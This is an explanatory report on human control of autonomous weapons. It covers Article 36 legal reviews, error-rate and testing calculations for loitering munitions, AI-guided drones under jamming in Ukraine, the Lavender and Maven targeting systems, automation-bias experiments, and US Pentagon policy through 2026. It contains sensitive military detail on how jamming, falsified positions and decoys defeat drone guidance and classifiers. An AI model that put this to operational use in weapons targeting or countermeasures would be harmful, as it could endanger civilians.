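The legal basis for weapons reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign organisation takes its name. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether users can direct it at lawful targets, and whether they can control its effects. Each state carries out its own review, and the article does not require it to publish the result.

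Because of the words "some or all circumstances", a reviewer who finds the brigade's autonomous munition lawful in open country but not in a town might approve it only for open country. Commanders then have to follow that limit. Boulanin and colleagues also want reviewers to make a first judgement about how much human control the weapon needs. They recommend involving reviewers during research and development, when engineers can still change the design.

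Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, suggests making reviews more systematic by asking what a person or machine would need to know to justify an attack. Classifying someone as a fighter must rest on good reasons as well as be correct, because a classification can be correct by luck. In one example, a drone normally combines its own image recognition with an operator's judgement and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, it has only its own camera and software, so it may no longer have sufficient grounds to attack and might have to withdraw. A reviewer could make withdrawal in these circumstances a condition of approval.

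Software updates cause trouble because a one-off review is based on the assumption that soldiers will use the same weapon that was reviewed. That is reasonable for an artillery shell, but retraining a classifier changes how it weighs the features of every image. Training it on new pictures of snow-covered lorries might make it better in winter and slightly worse in dust. Only further tests can show how far the earlier results apply to the new version.

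Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. An army that updated its software weekly could not keep up if every update required a full review, but if no update did, the legal approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use. A practical compromise is to freeze the version that soldiers may use, repeat the important tests after each retraining, and seek another legal review if the weapon's performance or purpose has changed. American policy already requires new tests after some changes.

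This compromise does not work for a weapon that keeps learning after launch. Boulanin and colleagues note that people have called such weapons "unpredictable by design". No reviewer can examine the version that will carry out the attack, because it does not exist at the time of the review.

### What an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means

A simple calculation with invented figures shows what limits on area, time and numbers can achieve. Suppose the classifier in the brigade's munition misidentifies 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as rocket launchers. If p is this error rate and n is the number of civilian vehicles the munition examines, the chance of at least one misidentification is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

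The planners first choose an area and a time limit within which the munition will examine about 200 civilian vehicles. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. They then halve both the area and the time. If traffic is spread evenly, the munition examines a quarter as many vehicles, and the chance of an error falls to about 5 per cent with the same classifier.

| Invented case | Civilian vehicles examined | Error rate | Chance of at least one error |
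|---|---|---|---|
| One munition, original limits | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| One munition, half the area and half the time | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Fifty munitions, each with the tighter limits | 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| One munition, tighter limits, worse conditions | 50 | 1 in 100 | 39% |

The third row shows why the ICRC wanted to limit the scale of use as well as area and time. An officer who launches one munition sees a 5 per cent risk of error and may consider it acceptable. If fifty officers do the same, at least one error is very likely, and the average is two or three. Somebody at headquarters has to add up the risks, because no single officer can see the total.

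An error here means a wrong classification, which may not lead to a strike because the munition might already have hit a real launcher or a supervisor might stop it in time. If there are no launchers in the area, however, every vehicle the munition accepts as a target is a mistake. The calculation also leaves out civilians close to real launchers, who could die even if the classifier made no errors.

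The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every vehicle carries the same risk. Real errors are often related. The classifier might identify nearly all civilian vehicles correctly but mistake one model of water tanker for a launcher every time. A munition sent to an area without these tankers would be safer than the table suggests, while one sent near a tanker depot would be much more dangerous. Fifty munitions with the same software would all make the same mistake. If errors cluster like this, the chance of at least one could be well below 92 per cent, but the average number of errors per operation would stay the same, so an operation with one error might have many.

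### What tests can establish

The planners can rely on the 1 in 1,000 figure only if someone has measured it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials on civilian vehicles without an error. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the classifier would get through 3,000 trials without an error no more than 5 per cent of the time, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05.

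Even a classifier with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would fail this test about a quarter of the time by making at least one error in 3,000 trials. If testers allow one error, they need about 4,700 trials. The trials must also be independent. If testers photograph 30 lorries 100 times each, they have 3,000 pictures but learn much less than they would from 3,000 different vehicles. Each retraining produces a new classifier, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

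The task is harder with large numbers of weapons. Suppose headquarters wanted to keep the chance of any error across all fifty munitions to 5 per cent. The error rate would have to be about 1 in 49,000, and testers would need roughly 146,000 trials without an error to demonstrate it. They could run that many only in simulation or on stored images, and would then have to show that the simulation or images resemble the battlefield. Better classifiers would make fewer errors, but testers would need even more trials to demonstrate the lower error rates.

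With enough trials, testers can establish an upper limit on the error rate for one version of the software in conditions like those of the test. They can also find weaknesses, such as the one involving the water tanker, and planners can keep the munition away from places where those weaknesses matter. For a weapon with a narrow task in stable surroundings, such as shooting down incoming shells over an empty sea, this may give users the reasonable certainty that Boulanin and colleagues require.

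Smoke, low sun or unfamiliar vehicles might give the classifier ten times the error rate it had on the range. With 50 civilian vehicles in the area, the chance of at least one error would then rise from 5 to about 39 per cent. That is higher than the 18 per cent the planners had considered before they tightened the limits, so the bad conditions would more than cancel the benefit of tightening them. The munition might not reveal the problem, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong identification.

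Deception is worse, because an enemy does not choose vehicles at random. Devitt (2023) imagines a ground robot whose software is 95 per cent confident that it has found an enemy truck when it is looking at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. That percentage measures how well the image fits what the software has learned, not how often it will be right against an opponent trying to fool it. Once an enemy finds a trick that works, he can use it every time, so the error rate from the test range no longer predicts the error rate in those encounters.

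Devitt's 2021 paper shows how a data feed's record of reliability can help an enemy who takes control of it. A tank crew is about to fire at a building when its feed shows civilians walking past. An enemy has secretly taken over the feed and faked these civilians, but by coincidence real civilians are there too. The crew correctly believes that civilians are present, and has good reason to, because the feed has always been reliable. But it would have believed this even if the street had been empty, and the enemy could just as easily have hidden real civilians.

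Planners cannot test for every trick, but they can choose limits that do not depend on recognising the target. A munition with one warhead that shuts down after twenty minutes will stay within those limits however badly its classifier performs. A boundary on a map is less secure because it depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy may be able to jam or falsify. The safest choice is a small area that people have recently checked for civilians, with a short time limit and somebody watching who can call the munition back.

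## 2022 to 2026: human control in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts off the operator who could watch a drone and call it back, and software then completes the attack. In Gaza and Iran, people kept the power to approve targets, but software suggested targets much faster than human staffs had. Most of the evidence comes from manufacturers, armies and anonymous soldiers, and outsiders can check little of it.

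### Jamming and onboard guidance

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching live video from its camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and once the noise at the drone's receiver is strong enough, the pilot's commands can't get through. The link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the enemy's jammers, and low enough for hills or buildings to block the signal.

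Engineers use onboard guidance to cover these last seconds. While the link still works, the pilot marks an object in the picture. Software tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into the object, without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of New York Times reporting, describes one such drone, the Bumblebee, from a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Bumblebee can still dive into its target after heavy jamming cuts the link to its pilot.

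The last human decision then comes at lock-on. The drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has picked the target, but nobody can stop it if the link is lost. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away hits its target about 18 seconds later, which is enough time for a soldier to surrender.

Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA, usually works in a similar way. Its operator watches the video and locks on to a target, and the munition holds the lock as it dives. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes faults in the Lancet-3's lock-on, including a last-minute diversion. An operator might correct such a fault, but not if the link to the munition is jammed.

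The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, can follow a marked object, and its maker claimed that its software could also recognise 64 types of Russian military object, New Scientist reported in October 2023. The company also said that the drone had attacked vehicles without human oversight, on a small scale. The only evidence given for these attacks is the company's statement. If it is true, the Saker Scout was an autonomous weapon on those flights, and the last human decision was to launch it or switch it to autonomous mode.

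Long-range drones leave a longer gap between launch and strike. A drone that flies 300 kilometres at 150 kilometres an hour arrives two hours after launch. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its "middle strike" drones use AI to navigate without reliable GPS and to identify targets in the final phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). Russia has a similar drone, the "Geran Seeker", a modified Shahed that can reportedly complete an attack after losing contact with its operator. That description comes from a machine-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine* (2026).

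Some of these attacks are legally straightforward. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones at military aircraft parked on Russian air bases, one of them 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that remote pilots launched the drones simultaneously. Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find*. A military aircraft on an air base was unlikely to stop being a lawful target after the remote pilot lost contact with the drone.

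### What onboard guidance does to hit rates

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation in the final phase of flight raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. By her estimate, units that had needed eight or nine drones to hit one target could now use one or two.

An improvement of that size would explain why both armies want onboard guidance, but the figures are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Pilots may save better drones for easier targets, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in reporting high figures. The figures also measure only hits on the intended object, not how often that object was the right target or how many civilians were near it.

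Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes AI as improving only particular functions, such as recognising targets, tracking them and navigating the last stretch. It also notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned". A Ukrainian announcement about autonomous drones may therefore refer to aircraft that a pilot steers throughout the flight.

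Stepanenko found in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using AI drones at scale. A year later, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevented direct control.

Armies can sometimes keep human control at the moment of use despite jamming. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries video and commands without radio. The pilot can watch until impact and can turn the drone away before it hits. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so these drones suit attacks near the front better than long-range strikes.

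### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous killing near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts his claim that ten drones in what he called "Terminator mode" cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a person choosing whom to attack. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this, and officially it does not field such weapons.

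The article also reports that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception. That is hard to reconcile with the Defence Ministry's account of its middle-strike drones, unless the ban covers only some weapons or functions. The Chasiv Yar claim still rests on one developer's account. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator log to verify an attack.

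Better evidence exists for a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators had wreckage to examine. A Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people (Kramer 2026, New York Times). According to The Insider, Ukrainian officials and experts said that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and that onboard AI, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the final target.

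According to Kruta in *Drone Guided Fully By AI Kills Three Civilians*, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in debris from this and several other attacks, but no antennas for receiving commands. The lack of antennas is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight. The computer shows only what the drone could have done, and the account of its training comes entirely from the Ukrainian side. News reports called these the first civilian deaths from a fully autonomous drone, but this is hard to establish because such attacks leave so few records.

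People still exposed civilians to the attack by deciding to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The drone killed them after it failed to get round a building, so even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. Whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on how specific a target has to be, because the operators chose the petrol station but the software apparently chose the tank.

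### The oil depot in Latvia

On 7 May 2026 drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and damaged four empty oil tanks in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border. Nobody was hurt. Three days later Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare for diverting them from targets in Russia, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). Latvia's defence minister resigned over the incident.

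Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, suggested that AI chose the tanks. He said that long-range drones can look for the kinds of target people have programmed them to find, and that the tanks looked like targets in Russia. He also pointed out that the drones had struck the same place. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* presents this as one possible explanation, without official confirmation.

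The shared impact point is weak evidence for his theory, because two drones with the same programmed destination and the same false satellite position could also end up in the same wrong place. At first it was unclear whether both drones had reached the depot. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* mentions drone debris there and a continuing search for the second drone's possible crash site. A later army inquiry found some shortcomings but led to no disciplinary penalties, and its report is classified, according to nra.lv's *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt* (2026).

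The strike and the drones' origin are established, Russian interference is Ukraine's explanation, and the role of AI is one officer's hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible because interference could have brought the drones to the wrong country, where image recognition could then have found something that matched the target profile. Kairišs told Resilience Media that a lost drone cannot distinguish a forest on the Russian side of the border from one on the Latvian side. An oil tank's appearance does not show which country it is in or whether it supplies an army, so planners have to account for both when they choose the area of attack. If an enemy falsifies the drone's position, the drone can still attack outside that area.

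### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

Israel's Lavender system recommended people as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the Israeli magazine +972, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender rated Palestinians by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one point marked about 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Officers often checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles.

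The officers also said that the army had decided in advance to let officers rely on Lavender's lists, after staff examined a random sample of several hundred of its recommendations and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army made this decision knowing that roughly one in ten people on the lists might have little or no connection to a militant group.

The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the army, analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and military orders.

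In a footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also doubt the early reports, citing a Washington Post investigation and calling the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. But they give no approval time of their own, and both accounts could be true, since commanders who accept a 10 per cent error rate may also see little reason for a long check. The allegation of twenty-second approvals is serious and comes from people who say they did the work, but no published record confirms how common such approvals were.

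### AI in the strikes on Iran

In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, report that US Central Command used it extensively, and that information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. They consider the system a major reason the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

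In an earlier exercise, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people and performed comparably to a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. The comparison covers only output and speed, so it does not show whether 20 people notice as many mistakes as 2,000 did.

Anthropic, which had a dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons, also supplied AI tools for the Iran operations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The statement does not specify which decisions are critical or how long people spend on them.

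During the war, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Maven's wide use in the campaign makes a possible role for AI worth investigating, but no public evidence has established that AI contributed to the choice of target. People have made similar mistakes without AI, as when they gave an American bomber the coordinates of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

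Software might also help prevent such mistakes. Several targeting specialists told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. This would give the reviewer information that the recommendation had left out.

### Experiments on trusting automated advice

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom to test how people handle advice from machines. Horowitz also co-wrote the 2015 CNAS paper on meaningful human control.

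Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an image with some of the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

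Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds with advice. In the AI condition, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI until they learn enough to see its limits. Participants also followed advice more often if they had done badly in practice or if the adviser was described as well tested.

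The result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because the main measure counts good and bad changes of answer together, and changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also had good reason to listen to almost any adviser, since they did little better than guessing in practice. They got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5.

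Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated right advice from wrong advice, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

| Measure | Young public | West Point cadets |
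|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as respondents in the public survey to make a mistake because of the AI's advice. They changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as untested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may help, though the experiment cannot separate these from other differences between the groups. The public survey took place in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and fewer than half the invited cadets took part. The cadets were also better at the task, but the AI still misled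 them less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

The last row of the table is less informative. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as algorithm aversion, but judging by the number of rounds, it appears to include those in which the AI agreed with participants who were already right and so had no reason to switch. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

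Neither experiment closely resembles wartime targeting. A cadet classifying ten drawings is not tired, has no commander demanding more targets and puts no life at risk. Neither experiment tested whether people notice a danger the machine fails to report. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

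### What brief approval shows

Supporters of control in advance can use Lavender to argue that human control at the moment of use is already minimal. On this view, an officer who approves a bombing after 20 seconds adds little to the decisions others have made about the software and the acceptable error rate. The American delegation at the United Nations had long made a similar point about operators who approve strikes by reflex. Bode and Watts would instead conclude that people need enough time and information to question the machine.

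The Lavender allegations fit the second view better. Patriot crews had to act within seconds because they believed a missile was coming, but most people on Lavender's list posed no threat that had to be met in 20 seconds. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 46 working days for 50 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, compared with about 206 hours in total at 20 seconds each. The longer check would have been slow and expensive, but a large army could have done it. The short approvals, if the officers described them accurately, resulted from a choice about staff and pace.

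Even with more time, an officer who checked only that a target was male could not have discovered that the software had mistaken a civilian man for a fighter. A useful review needs evidence independent of the software's recommendation, and an officer with the authority to reject that recommendation.

Even then, people can be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorising his Ranger platoon to fire during a long battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos wants AI to flag contradictions in such evidence while a person keeps the final decision. His case shows how such a tool might help, but also that agreement between several reports is not necessarily a reliable check.

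Better review does not help a drone pilot whose link has failed. If an army cannot keep the link open, it must either rely on limits set before launch or not attack. Lavender is a reason to be cautious about relying on earlier decisions. In the officers' account, the most consequential decision was made in advance, when the Israeli army accepted that about one recommendation in ten would be wrong.

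An army could test whether its approvals are more than a formality by adding known false targets to the reviewers' queue, without any risk of a real strike, and counting how many they reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If reviewers approve nearly all the false targets, they need more time, better information or fewer cases.

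## 2023 to 2026: United States policy

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. It relies on officials, engineers and testers to make sure beforehand that commanders can exercise judgement when they use a weapon. The Pentagon set out this preparatory work in more detail in 2023. In 2026 it shortened some reviews and proposed a much smaller budget for its chief tester, while senators tried to write stricter tests into law.

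### The January 2023 directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest public version of the American rules, replaced the 2012 directive on 25 January 2023. Designers must still build weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the directive still doesn't define "appropriate". Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, called the changes minor and told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

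The 2012 text allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" but did not define the term. The 2023 text defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general class or type of target. A crew that sends a munition to attack any air-defence radar in an area is therefore almost certainly using an autonomous weapon, however small the area.

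The definition is less clear once a group scatters. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have dispersed by the time the swarm arrives, and it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The commander approved an attack on those tanks, but the software would have to identify them.

The new text also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the area its commander intended, while the old text limited only the time. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or request further input.

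Senior officials still have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

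Before development, their checks include whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, their checks include whether someone will watch for changes in the weapon's data, surroundings or use that could make it fail.

A new working group advises programme managers on whether a weapon needs this review and how to prepare for it. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense that it had required a review without explaining how to start one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would make approval easier to get.

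### Exemptions and waivers

The directive also exempts more weapons from senior review than before. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles were already exempt. The 2023 text adds supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, and allows the weapon to be outside the base it protects. As before, defensive systems are exempt only if they attack equipment, not people.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on what "defending" means. An armed robot carrying supplies through enemy territory could fire in self-defence at a formation of tanks, which usually have crews inside.

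Breaking Defense also read the new text as allowing a networked defence system to fire after its remote supervisor has lost contact. The definitions count against this reading, because operators must be able to end a supervised weapon's engagements even when the system fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A system that nobody can stop once an enemy jams the link arguably does not qualify for the exemption.

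The deputy secretary of defence can still waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 waiver clause did not allow legal review to be waived, but the new clause omits that exception. However, a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to review the legality of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify.

The Pentagon does not publish the results of its senior review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon or changed its design. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. By January 2023 officials would not tell campaigners whether that was still true. In September 2023 the Pentagon again declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal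 autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

More disclosure to Congress would help. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a provision that would require the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration. Congress would then know about the exceptions, but not the quality of the ordinary reviews.

### Testing and retesting

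The directive's rules on realistic testing also apply to exempt weapons, whichever purchasing route the armed services use. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for these tests and judges whether the weapons under the office's oversight have met them.

After the first operational tests, any change to the weapon requires further checks that its critical safety features still work. If an update creates a new operating state, such as a new search mode, the chief tester can require tests of how the weapon behaves in that state. If it changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, testers may have to retest the whole system. Such transitions can be deadly. In April 2003, a Patriot battery was in automatic mode when an order to ready its launchers also caused one to fire, killing an American pilot.

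A weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not define "substantially", so somebody has to decide whether retraining an image classifier is a large enough change. A radar-hunting munition moved from open desert to a city would probably need a new review.

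The reviewing officials must also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming is useful when a fault appears in the field, but each correction needs testing too, and an army under attack may not want to wait for the tests.

The directive requires testers to reduce the chance and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it does not define those levels numerically. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot judge how demanding a test is.

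Much depends on the office of the Pentagon's chief tester, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts in May 2025. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Testing would continue, because the armed services run many of the tests themselves, but the cuts would leave fewer independent people to set standards, order retests and challenge programme managers who want to move on.

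The Pentagon tightened one software rule with guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers remain accountable for code that AI helps them write, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which AI models and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The requirements should make faults easier to trace, but reviewing code does not show how a weapon will behave on a battlefield.

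### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 a defence official said Directive 3000.09 maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that need no operator once someone has activated them.

The Pentagon has also said, more narrowly, that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This is easier to reconcile with the directive, because the decision to launch could count as critical. But the statement would then be true even if a munition chose its own target two hours after launch, and few people who heard it would expect that.

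The official may have been describing current practice accurately. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but that the Pentagon had never directly denied deploying them.

People can keep more control over a weapon than its technology requires. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can find and track targets and coordinate with one another. The company markets them with an operator who can intervene, but in 2023 its chief executive said that in practice an operator decides whether each drone attacks. An army could drop that requirement without buying new drones. The directive partly guards against this, because commanders need the senior officials' approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside an exemption. But those officials are free to give it, regardless of what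 a spokesperson has said.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

A revised manual on how American forces choose targets anticipates a smaller role for people. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 but has not announced or published it, although it is unclassified. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. The manual describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

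These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting. They do not authorise any weapon, and the directive's approval rules still apply. The manual also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

Even so, the manual shows that military planners do not assume a human will always be in the loop. If AI initiates an attack, the person monitoring it is at most on the loop. The Patriot crews of 2003 had that role in automatic mode and could not perform it well. The future systems the manual describes would need better interfaces and training than those crews had, and better tests of whether people can intervene.

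### An order for a new directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no text or announcement of a new directive had come to light by early December. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one, since it could have done so without publicity, as it did with the targeting manual.

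The memorandum gives conflicting guidance on the update. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the newest AI models available without delay, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. This requirement is closer to control during use than anything the 2023 directive requires of all autonomous weapons. Agencies must also develop standard testing methods and plan an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

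Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he supported its emphasis on commanders' accountability but questioned whether people would trust this White House to carry it out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes to the directive but not for a thorough rewrite. He told Breaking Defense that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen" (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

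In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He warned that an enemy might trigger an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly, and that other countries might then restrict American access to bases or airspace. He asked for answers by 26 June, and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS that month.

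Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the update to cover more than drones and missiles. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that software is an autonomous weapon if it can choose targets and direct other weapons to strike them without further human intervention. The directive already requires an operator to select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, so a drone that attacks a target chosen by software should not count as semi-autonomous. Without the proposed definition, it might still be classified that way because it attacks only the target it receives. The definition would also make the software harder to overlook, since the directive's reviews apply to weapon systems and the software may be part of a separate command network. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, so they do not intend the definition to slow its development.

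### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

The clearest shortening of earlier stages came in a memo on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Unauthorised drones had been appearing over American bases, and commanders often waited months for permission to use equipment against them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo made several changes:

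- Lawyers should generally complete a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials must reuse approvals and test results from other services to speed up comparable decisions.
- If testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials should grant interim or conditional approval while the remaining paperwork continues.
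- Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force on counter-drone systems. If officials do not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

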